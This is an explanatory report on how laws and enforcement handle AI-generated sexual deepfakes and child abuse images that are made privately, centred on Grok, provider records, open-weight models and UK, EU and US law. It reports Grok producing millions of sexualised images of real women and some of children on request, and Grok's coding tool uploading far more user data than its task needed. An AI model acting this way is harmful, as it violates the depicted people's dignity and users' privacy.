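# Enforcing content rules against private use of AI tools

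## Who can see what an AI tool produces

Some people use generative AI tools to make forbidden text, images and video, such as sexual pictures of real people without their consent, sexual images of children, and threats against someone they know. Legislators and internet companies mostly wrote their rules on harmful content with publication in mind. Someone posts the content, another person sees it and complains, and a company or court deals with it. But a person can make the same content with an AI tool without posting it anywhere.

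Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has produced pictures both publicly and privately. It has a public account on the social network X. Around New Year 2026, users there replied to photos of women and told Grok to put the women in bikinis. The altered pictures appeared in the threads as posts that anyone could see, including the women. Grok also has its own app and website, where only the person who asks for a picture sees it unless they share it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European NGO AI Forensics, distinguishes between Grok's output on X, which is public by default, and the output of a separate chatbot, which the user decides whether to share.

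The uproar that followed was mostly about the pictures that outsiders could see, and the company acted on those first. On 9 January xAI stopped most users on X from making images for free, but the separate app still made them for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X tightened its limits again the following week, but Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that the restrictions still did not extend to the app or the website.

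Both parts of Grok are run by a provider, a company that offers an AI model as a service and receives what users type or upload. The app and website are a standalone chatbot, where a user interacts only with the AI. Anything a user makes there and shows to nobody is unpublished output. A provider can try to prevent forbidden output with safeguards, which are measures inside the model or service such as refusing a request or blocking a finished picture. Some people do without a provider by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run on their own machine and alter, including the safeguards.

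### One image in four steps

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of Grok's public replies, divides the older way of making a fake sexual image into four steps. The person gets a tool, gets a photo of the target, generates the image in private, and then distributes it elsewhere.

Getting the tool is the more visible part of his preparations. He probably looks for a nudification tool, software that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, and sellers of such tools need customers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the businesses around them: search engines and advertising platforms that lead people to the tools, app stores, developer platforms, and payment processors. Each company may have a record of its part, such as a download or a card payment, but none learns what he makes with the tool. A researcher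 or regulator can find the tool as he did, by searching for it. If he prefers an open-weight model, the site that hosts the files can record the download and can also remove the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such removals as a significant barrier for casual users. A determined user can find a copy elsewhere, and nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded.

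The source photo gives investigators little evidence of who made an explicit fake. It can be a yearbook picture or a holiday snap from social media. The platform that hosts the snap may log that the maker's account opened it, but it will have logged the woman's friends too, and saving the photo to make a fake looks much like saving it for any other reason. Before generative AI, an explicit picture of a real woman meant that someone had taken it or obtained it, as *Traces of Abuse* (2026) points out, and an investigator could start by asking who that might be. Now the source can be a picture that anyone could open.

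When someone uploads a photo to a standalone chatbot and types a request, he and the provider are the only parties to the exchange. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no one else is involved. An account with an AI service would be a useful new trace for investigators, but *Traces of Abuse* notes that they cannot easily get access to such accounts and may not know that they exist.

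If the user shares the image, other people can find out about it. The platform has it on its servers, a researcher can collect it, and a regulator can ask the platform about it. The colleague in the image may find it or hear about it from a friend, but she may not. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes one abuser who complained that too many people were using Grok openly under women's posts and would spoil it for the rest: "Should be done in private groups." When an image is shared in a closed group, a whole office can see it before the woman in it does.

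Grok's account on X combined the four steps into one. The tool was built into the platform, the photo was often already there, and generating an image also posted it. Outsiders could therefore watch images being generated, which they usually can't do. This makes X an unusually good place to gather evidence, though people who request such images in public may well differ from those who prefer to do so in private.

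What each party can see depends mostly on where the model runs and where its output goes.

| | Chatbot that posts in public | Standalone chatbot | Open-weight model on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | All four steps | All four steps | All four steps |
| Provider | The request, the photo, the image and the post | The request, the photo and the image, but not where the image goes next | There is none; a hosting site may record the download |
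| Platform | The request and the image, as posts | Nothing of the image until someone posts it | Nothing of the image until someone posts it |
| Researcher | Posts that are still up | The tool on offer, answers to the researcher's own tests, links that users share | Model files on offer, images that someone posts |
| Victim | The post, if she comes across it | Nothing, unless the image reaches her | Nothing, unless the image reaches her |
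| Regulator | Posts, its own tests, records that it orders the company to produce | The tool on offer, its own tests, company records where its powers extend that far | Model files on offer, images that someone posts |

A regulator can compel answers, which a researcher or a victim cannot. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, sent X legally binding demands for information during its investigation of Grok's images. In February 2026 it also announced that it would test X and Grok on X using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. But in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, because the UK's online safety law only partly covers a conversation between one user and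 a chatbot. It continued to press xAI for answers about the risks. What a regulator can see therefore depends on the technology and on its statute, which a parliament can change.

### What reaches the provider's server

A chatbot app on a phone sends the request and any photo over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back the result. The provider therefore holds the request, any photo and the result for at least as long as the job takes. After that, it largely decides how long to keep them, within any limits set by law.

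AI providers' privacy policies give them broad access to what people do with their tools. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company, which makes ChatGPT, collects prompts and uploaded files, images, audio and video, along with the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the time of the request and details of the device. It also says that OpenAI monitors content for misuse, may keep some material after users delete it, and may pass information to the authorities. The privacy policy quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* similarly covers what users enter into Grok, including images, and what Grok produces. AI tools can also upload more than the user realizes. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which Grok's coding tool uploaded vastly more data than its task required.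 Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded up to then.

None of this means that a person at the company has looked. When a provider "can see" an image, that can mean anything from a program checking it in a split second to an employee reading the whole conversation, and the difference matters a great deal to the user.

When the provider keeps a record, the police can ask for it. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a search warrant for one man's conversations with Grok. The FBI says it received the prompts for many pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled a woman he knew. These are allegations in an affidavit that is mainly about a campaign of harassment and threats against the husband of the woman he knew, with the videos included as further evidence. The case is good evidence that private output can leave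 a retrievable record with a provider, but much weaker evidence that anyone would have looked for that record if he had only made the videos.

When someone runs an AI model on a home computer, there is normally no company record of its output to request. The model's files are on the disk, the computer's own processor does the calculation, and the picture is saved to a folder, so the whole process can run without an internet connection. Someone could write software around the model that reports back to its maker, but the model works without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a benefit of open-weight models, since people can keep sensitive data off other companies' servers. A doctor or a lawyer might want one for that reason.

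Some offenders also prefer AI tools that no provider can monitor. The Internet Watch Foundation is a UK charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which many laws define to include realistic AI-generated images. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes users of dark-web forums warning one another off cloud services, for fear that the provider will retain data and trace them. Some of those forums ban members who try such services. These communities care unusually strongly about anonymity, and the people who made their requests to Grok in public plainly had no such worry. But the findings suggest that closer checking by providers would catch careless users more readily than careful ones.

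An AI tool that sends nothing to anyone can still leave traces. Police who seize the computer can examine what is on it, and the Internet Watch Foundation notes that image files sometimes contain details of the model and software used to make them, though users can often remove these details. Someone can also run an open-weight model on a rented cloud machine, in which case another company's servers handle the request.

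### Four kinds of rule

The man with the fake nude of his colleague may be breaking several rules at once, and they apply at different moments.

A user who sends an AI-generated picture to friends or posts it becomes subject to rules on publishing, which may apply in much the same way whether or not AI was used. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the UK regulates an AI-generated image shared by a user on a social network in the same way as content made by a person. Rules on making or possessing images apply as soon as the image exists, even if nobody else has seen it. Countries differ on how far these rules go, and often treat images of children differently from images of adults. In its statement on X, Ofcom lists creating, possessing and sharing as separate matters.

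Rules on supplying a tool are aimed at whoever made or sold him the software, whatever he did with it afterwards. The Internet Watch Foundation describes one from a UK bill that was close to passing in March 2026, which would make it a crime to supply an image generator for child sexual abuse. (The same clause covers possessing one, so the line between supplier and user is not always neat.)

A company writes its own terms of use and can enforce them without a court, by refusing a request or closing an account. These terms can be stricter than the law or looser than many people would like. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, xAI acknowledges in its terms that Grok may generate "sexual situations" but bans its use for harm or abuse. An open-weight model may come with a licence that forbids the same things, but there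 is no provider to check how people use the model.

A rule against making or possessing an image applies even if the image is never published, unlike a rule against publishing it. But somebody still has to find out that the image exists before the rule can be enforced.

### Why enforcement usually starts with a post

People can only complain about content they have seen. Conger and her colleagues quote a woman who replied "Immediately delete this" to a sexualised image of herself on X in January 2026. She could reply because Grok had posted the image where she would find it. If the same user had made the picture in the app and kept it, she would have had nothing to reply to. Takedown notices have the same limit, because they must identify the item and its location, and unpublished output has no public address. Ofcom's advice to worried members of the public begins "If you come across something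 online". AI Forensics describes platform moderation in general as reactive, because it deals with content that already exists, once someone has flagged it.

Conversations shared by link fall between private and public use. Many chatbots let a user create a link to a conversation, and AI Forensics warns that such links can expose the conversation to search engines even if the user never posts it on a platform. Outsiders occasionally see private use this way, but they have no reason to think that the people who create links are typical users.

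Researchers can see little more than complainants can. An EU rule allows them to ask the largest platforms for data, but the route that Fontana and colleagues tried covers only data that is already public, and X still refused their request. They instead collected Grok's public replies through measurement accounts, probably against X's rules, and some of the pictures were gone before they could retrieve them. They also could not tell whether the person in a picture had consented to it, and they could not observe private use of Grok at all. Open-weight models are even harder to study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists their spread and use among the things that are difficult to find out as more of them appear. The Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts search for this material, calls what it can observe "only a partial view". A lack of complaints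 therefore does not show that people are making few such images.

The four steps differ in how much anyone can enforce and in how much enforcement burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Acting against a tool's supplier doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations, but a broad rule would also take general-purpose image models away from people who use them innocently. Monitoring who saves photographs would put every reader of a yearbook under suspicion and achieve very little. A check at the moment of generation can prevent the image, but a provider has to check every request to find the forbidden ones, and for a model on a home computer, someone would have to inspect the computer. Waiting for distribution intrudes least on everyone else, but by then other people have the image.

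## Laws on publishing, making, possessing and supplying the tool

A prosecutor could charge the man who has a fake nude of his colleague under several kinds of law, each requiring different evidence. A publishing charge requires the post or message. A making charge requires the picture, something that ties him to it, and usually the colleague's statement that she did not consent. A case against whoever sold him the tool requires none of this, because an investigator can read the adverts and test the product.

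### Publishing

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to both users and companies. It criminalised sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, and explicitly included deepfakes, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) points out. Companies have separate duties to reduce the risk of illegal content on their services and to remove it when it appears. Those duties have applied since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of parliament (Woodhouse, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company without proving who made any particular picture. It has to show that the company's systems fell short, for instance because nobody assessed the risk properly or because illegal posts stayed up, and the evidence for that is in the posts and the company's files.

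The Act covers services where users can share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Grok does at least one of them, since it can generate pornography, but Ofcom explained in February 2026 that the Act can cover a chatbot without covering everything it produces. If a chatbot makes a picture without searching the web, and other users can't see it, the only duty that can apply is to use effective age checks to keep children from accessing pornography. Ofcom could therefore look into xAI's age checks, but not into the fake nudes that adults made with the standalone app.

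Ministers called this a loophole, but Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, argues that the word understates the problem, because legislators built the whole Act around limiting the spread of content. "User-generated content" must be something another user may encounter. A company assessing its risks has to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, a test that fits poorly with a picture in a private chat. In 2024 Ofcom suggested a broader reading, under which anything produced by a chatbot that one user builds and others can use would count as user-generated, but Rei-Anderson doubts it. Adding chatbots to the list of regulated services might therefore achieve little, since the duties would still be about spread.

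The government now has the power to change those duties. In March 2026, Hanson and Levitt told peers in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI, and proposed a clause that would let ministers use regulations to bring in services the Act didn't cover. The clause became law in April as part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, ministers may use the power for two purposes: to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content, and the risk that people use AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that companies must take proactive steps against.

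The second purpose could matter more for private use. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult is now a crime in itself, and the new Act makes it a priority offence, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Ministers could therefore require chatbot providers to guard against users making such images, even if nobody else would see them.

They have not yet done so. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation, running into late January 2027, and announced it in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals would apply the illegal-content rules to conversational AI, media generators and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). The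 gap that Ofcom described remains until regulations follow.

Some critics think the power is too broad. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* describes an amendment that would let ministers alter any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Rei-Anderson is more worried that providers might conclude they have to monitor individual conversations to comply, and that sites hosting open-weight models might have to examine each model for possible illegal uses.

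The EU's Digital Services Act also focuses on content that other people can see. A company that stores material for its users can be liable if it knows that a particular item is illegal and fails to act, and a notice reporting the item has to give its exact location. Heavier duties apply to "online platforms", which the Act defines as services that spread users' material to the public. The largest platforms have to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. X is one of these, which allowed the Commission to open an investigation of Grok's public images in January 2026. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or send.

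In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is genuine or a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly published it, that the person depicted did not consent, and that the accused either meant to harm that person or did. They must also prove that the person had not willingly exposed, in public or for money, what the image shows, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image is of a child.

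The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which must include enough information for the platform to find the image. The UK's Crime and Policing Act contains a similar 48-hour rule. Congress wrote the US duty mainly for services that provide a forum for users' content, which does not obviously describe a standalone chatbot. Neither the crime nor the removal duty applies to someone who makes a picture and keeps it, because they have not published it.

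### Making and possessing

For most of the time deepfakes have existed, a man in England could legally make a sexual deepfake of an adult colleague, as long as he did not share it or threaten to. Parliament made this an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the government was slow to bring the offence into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* says the uproar over Grok prompted the government to act. Creating such an image, or asking for one, has been a crime since 6 February 2026.

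To convict him of creating the picture, a prosecutor has to prove that he did so intentionally, that the colleague did not consent, and that he had no reasonable grounds to think she did. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove a sexual or malicious motive. Paying a stranger on a forum to make the picture is one way to commit the request offence, even if the stranger never delivers. A friend who only receives and keeps the picture has neither created nor requested it.

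None of this is hard to prove once the police have the picture and the colleague is willing to give evidence. Getting that far is harder, because unless she learns of the picture, the police need other grounds to search his computer or demand his provider's records. A case is most likely to start when a partner comes across the picture or when officers search the computer for another reason. In the FBI case involving Grok, for example, investigators already had a campaign of threats to investigate.

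In the UK, merely possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime, whether the image is real or artificial, and consent is irrelevant. A prosecutor must show that the image is of a prohibited kind and that the accused knowingly had it, so one seized laptop can provide all the evidence needed. The English courts also treat saving a copy from the internet as "making" an image, which leaves little practical difference between making and possessing.

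The police still need a reason to look. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new power for customs officers to make someone unlock a device at the border, but only if they reasonably suspect that the person is carrying abuse images. The suspicion has to come from somewhere, such as a tip from abroad or a company's report. (What companies must report is a separate question, which comes up later with their logs.)

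EU law leaves much more of this to national governments. A 2024 directive on violence against women, which member states have until June 2027 to implement, requires them to criminalise creating a sexual deepfake only if the creator then makes it accessible to the public. The EU's 2011 directive on child abuse images lets member states exempt a realistic artificial image that its creator keeps for private use, provided that the creator used no real abuse material to produce it and there is no risk of it spreading. It is unclear how the first condition applies to someone who uses an AI model that others trained, perhaps on data that included such material.

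#### The American right to possess

American law on private possession starts with *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene material. Police had found three reels of film in his desk while searching his house for evidence of bookmaking. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, "a State has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what to read or watch. Georgia had argued that obscene films might corrupt their viewers or lead them to crime, but the court accepted neither as a reason to control what someone watches at home.

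Over the next few years, the court refused to extend the right to selling obscene material, or to importing or transporting it, even for private use. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban the private possession of child sexual abuse images, finding that Ohio's reasons differed from Georgia's. Ohio wanted to protect the children in the images by shrinking the market for such material and by encouraging people to destroy images that would otherwise follow a child for life. It also wanted to stop abusers from using the images to groom other children.

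An AI-generated image of a child who does not exist falls between the two cases. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual child pornography, including computer-generated images, partly because making it did not involve abusing a child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law. It covers drawings and computer images of children only if they are obscene, roughly meaning that they are sexual, offensive by community standards, and without serious value.

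Prosecutors used that law against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whom they accused of using the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. In February 2025 the trial judge in *United States v. Anderegg* dismissed the possession charge. He reasoned that because the images showed no real child, *Osborne* did not apply and *Stanley* protected the private possession of obscene material at home. He let the other charges stand, including the one for producing the images.

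*Stanley* concerned what a man may keep and watch, and the judge did not read it as a right to produce, even though a person who makes an image on his own computer will ordinarily possess it too. According to the prosecutors, the case came to light after Anderegg sent images to a teenage boy on Instagram, which reported his account. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so on its own it does not stop federal prosecutors elsewhere from charging people with private possession.

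These cases don't settle what an American state may do about a private fake of a real adult. The man who makes one could rely on *Stanley*, because he is alone at home with a picture. The colleague in the picture could reply that the reasoning in *Osborne* fits better, because the state would be protecting her rather than the viewer's morals. Several appeals courts have accepted a version of that argument for children and upheld convictions for images that put a real child's face on an adult's body.

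### Supplying the tool

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has banned some AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. For these, the authority mainly has to prove the purpose, and the seller's own advertising may be enough evidence. The ban also covers general tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce forbidden images without much technical alteration, but only if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent such images and to correct misuse once it is discovered.

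The regulation's preamble says adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent forbidden images, or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable tricks. A regulator can check much of this with its own tests, without seeing anything a customer has made. But the preamble also lists detecting abuse as a possible measure, alongside filtering and training the model to refuse, and suggests that companies that control access to their systems could track and report misuse, within privacy law. So a rule about the product can still give its provider a reason to monitor users.

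For images of adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexual activity, unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A checkbox where the user promises that the person depicted agreed is unlikely to meet that standard. Under the preamble, a tool made for such images should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The preamble also excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a plain bikini edit of the kind that started the uproar over Grok would often fall outside the ban. English law goes somewhat further, because it treats a person as being in an intimate state when only underwear covers their breasts, buttocks or genitals.

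The ban also applies to using a tool for these purposes, but probably not to private use. The ban on use covers only "deployers", and the AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, exclude anyone who uses an AI system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A studio that makes sexual fakes for paying customers is a deployer. Whether someone who makes one for himself has committed a crime depends on the country he lives in.

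The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms. Grok fits both descriptions. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a small nudification site that runs on someone else's open-weight model. The AI Office can demand access to a system, order a company to keep records and inspect its premises in the EU. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so investigating a provider should not lead to investigations of individual users. The maximum fine under *Article 99* of the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover.

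The UK relies on criminal law instead. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for that use, so the prosecution does not have to prove what the supplier intended. A site with a name like "undress her" would probably meet that test. An ordinary photo editor that someone has misused clearly should not, and a general image model with a setting for sexual content is a less certain case.

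A supplier who meets the description can avoid conviction by proving that he took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. "Thing" includes programs, files and services, so the offence can apply to an altered open-weight model as well as to a website. It can also apply to a chatbot. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new crime of making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, which may be this offence. A site that hosts its users' files is not liable for a file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out.

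A second offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers generators of child sexual abuse images, and possession alone is enough to commit it. According to Osborne Clarke, these generators include models that people have optimised to produce such images, which earlier law did not cover. The police could therefore bring a case over a model on someone's disk without finding any images. They would have to show that someone had made or adapted the model for this purpose, so an ordinary image model that could also produce such images would not qualify.

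| | EU ban | UK offence: intimate images | UK offence: child abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can break it | Providers, and professional users who act for the forbidden purpose | Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers the tool | The same people, and anyone who possesses it |
| How the law treats safeguards | A general tool is legal if its safeguards are reasonable and adequate | The defendant must prove that he took all reasonable steps | No such defence, though a supplier or possessor can prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was |
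| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 3 years in prison, a fine or both | 5 years in prison, a fine or both |
| In force | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Not yet, as of late July 2026 |

Testing a product can break laws like these, a problem both legislatures addressed. The UK offences exempt Ofcom, people who help it with its online safety work, and anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime. The EU's ban permits legitimate tests of whether a system can produce child abuse images, where national law allows them. Independent researchers are less certain than regulators about where the protection ends.

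The seller may also be hard to reach, even when the case can be proved. Many nudification sites reveal little about who owns them or where the owners are, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) noted that nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU one day into the ban. That count is a baseline, taken too early to show whether the ban works.

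Minnesota has also passed a law against nudification, which xAI has sued to challenge under the First Amendment. A 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to disable nudification for people in the state, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. *Stanley* offers a supplier limited help, since the Supreme Court never extended the right to possess obscene material to a right to provide it. A company with a general image model can argue more persuasively that a badly drafted law could also deprive its customers of images that the First Amendment protects, such as satire or consensual nudes. The strength of that argument depends on the wording of the law and on how precisely a provider can block prohibited images without blocking protected ones.

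### Whether private making is the law's business

Britain has given two different answers in four years to the question of whether making an intimate image without sharing it should be a crime. In 2022 the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended that it should not be. The Commission accepted that making such an image was a violation, but it thought the more serious harm came from sharing and threats, which it wanted to criminalise. It also doubted that the police could enforce a rule against making alone.

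By 2025 Parliament had decided otherwise. The tools had become cheap and easy to use, and campaigners, led in the House of Lords by Charlotte Owen, pressed for an offence based only on consent. Earlier government drafts had required proof that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause distress. Owen and her allies objected that the maker could deny this, perhaps by calling the picture a joke or an experiment. They had a point, because a file on a laptop is little evidence of why someone made it.

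A case in Minnesota partly explains the change of mood. In 2024 a group of women learned that a man they knew had used an online service to make sexual fakes of more than 80 women from their social media photos. There was no evidence that he had shared any of them, and CNBC reported in 2025 that he had apparently broken no law. The women were still distressed, and several later campaigned for the state's nudification bill. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU ban, made a similar case for it in the Parliament's *AI Act*, saying that the apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women".

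One objection is that the women suffered because they found out, and would have felt nothing if the man had deleted the pictures the day before. But the law already punishes a man who films his lodger in the shower, whether or not she discovers the camera, and most people would say that he wronged her from the start. The two cases differ, though, because the man with the camera learns what his lodger looks like undressed, while the man with the AI tool learns nothing about his colleague from an invented body. His picture is closer to a very vivid fantasy, which nobody proposes to punish.

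The political scientist Carl Öhman turned this into a puzzle he called the "pervert's dilemma" in a 2020 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent, but acceptable to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without asking. Yet if the maker never shows the deepfake to anyone, it is hard to name a difference that makes the deepfake wrong and the fantasy acceptable, so either the fantasy is worse than people think or the deepfake is less bad.

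Öhman's solution is to judge deepfake pornography as a social practice rather than as one man making one picture. Its targets are overwhelmingly women, and he argues that taking part is wrong because the practice helps to degrade women as a group. Private fantasies do not play the same role. His argument explains why people can object to the practice even when they struggle to identify the injury in a single case. It is weaker as a ground for punishment, because criminal courts generally convict people for what they did to someone, not for their share in a social pattern. It better supports rules on suppliers, whose products make the practice possible on a large scale.

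Other philosophers have asked whether the image itself wrongs the person it depicts. Adrienne de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that people have a claim not to be portrayed in realistic digital form in ways they would object to. On that view, the colleague has a complaint as soon as the file exists. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins (2023), in *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations*, argue that spreading a sexual fake is wrong in itself because it interferes with how other people see the person depicted, and so with her control over her social identity. They find private creation worrying, but conclude that it may not be inherently wrong, since nobody else's view of her has changed.

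A practical reply to the dilemma is that a picture, unlike a fantasy, can leak. A thief, a repair shop or an angry ex-partner can copy the file, and if the man used an online service, the company may have a copy too. He has created a risk for his colleague without asking her, and she will be the one harmed if the picture gets out. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who campaigned for the English offence, stressed this threat when she argued in 2024 for criminalising creation. The strength of the argument depends on how often private pictures leak, which is difficult to measure. The argument is also weaker for a picture that someone makes on an offline computer and deletes within the hour, and the English offence makes no exception for that.

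The opposing worry, raised in *Stanley*, is about the state inspecting what people look at alone at home. The English offence and the EU ban limit this intrusion by applying only to realistic images. A man may still write a pornographic story about his colleague or make an unrealistic drawing of her. This limit spares most of what people have traditionally done with their imaginations, but it makes the crime depend on how realistic the picture is. A defender of the rule can say that realism is what makes a leak damaging, because people may believe the picture or react as though they did.

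The Law Commission's doubt about enforcement still applies. If the police act only when a picture turns up, they will miss nearly everyone who is careful, and those they catch will often be people who confided in someone or kept everything. Supporters can answer that this is true of many crimes that happen in private, and that a woman who finds a folder of such pictures can at least now call the police. Some people will also stop once they know that it is illegal, though the English offence is too recent to show how many. It is also easier to justify banning a tool, or regulating a chatbot, when what its users do with it is already a crime.

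The same connection worries civil libertarians. Once making this material in private is a crime, the obvious next step for a government that wants better enforcement is to ask providers to search everyone's conversations for it. Whether such searches are justified depends on how much of this material people make and how well the tools' safeguards already prevent it.

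## Counts of what is posted, and glimpses of what is not

Several groups counted the sexual images in Grok's public replies in early 2026, and their results range from 3% to 65%. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, covered the last week of December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) and the New York Times article by Conger and colleagues covered the peak that followed. AI Forensics counted again in mid-January. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology collected their data in February and March, after X had tightened its limits.

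| Count | Dates | What had to be there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | A realistic-looking person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised imagery of a woman | At least 41%, based on 525,000 images |
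| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | A person in minimal attire | Below 10% of sampled images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | An explicit request for a sexualised image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | About 3% of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image |

### Why 53%, 41% and 3% can all be right

Bouchaud's 53% counts every image that a Google model judged to show someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The count includes men in swimming trunks and women who asked Grok to edit their own photos to show them in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted swimwear, and added sexual poses and situations, which probably accounts for some of the gap between 53% and 65%. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They used one AI model to find the women and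 another to decide whether an image was sexual, checked a selection by hand, and chose a cautious estimate.

The Delft definition is much narrower because it depends on the request as well as the picture. The January studies could count a picture of an invented woman in underwear, but the Delft study required a user to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person.

The dates of the counts matter at least as much. Using an analytics company's data, Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. People were joining a craze that was largely about bikinis. When AI Forensics repeated its count two weeks later, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than a tenth. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. But by then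 mostly paying users could make images on X, so the people making requests had changed as well as Grok's responses.

The denominators differ too. Fontana and colleagues' 65% is a share of the conversations in which Grok made an image. They had collected about two million public conversations, most of which involved no picture, and the same cases make up roughly one in 1,300 of those. Both figures are accurate, so Grok's defenders and critics could each quote the one that supports their side.

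None of the counts from the peak measured consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not analyse the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether the person had agreed or was already wearing a bikini in the photo. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* noted in early January that a sizable part of the visible feed seemed to come from adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures to profit from the attention. In the Delft data, an annotator found 57 of 1,526 cases in which the user wrote as though the picture was of them. Removing those cases lowers the result only from 3.05% to 2.94%. The wording is weak evidence of consent, as the researchers acknowledge, since anyone can write "me".

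### From percentages to millions

Both totals come from multiplying the percentage found in a sample by an estimate of all the images Grok posted. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate applied its 65% to 4.6 million images over 11 days and got about 3 million. Their estimates of all the images posted are close because the two extra days in the longer period came before the steepest rise.

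With 20,000 randomly chosen images, chance could shift the 65% by less than a percentage point. Errors in the definition and in the classifier, the program that sorted the images, matter more. The Center's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

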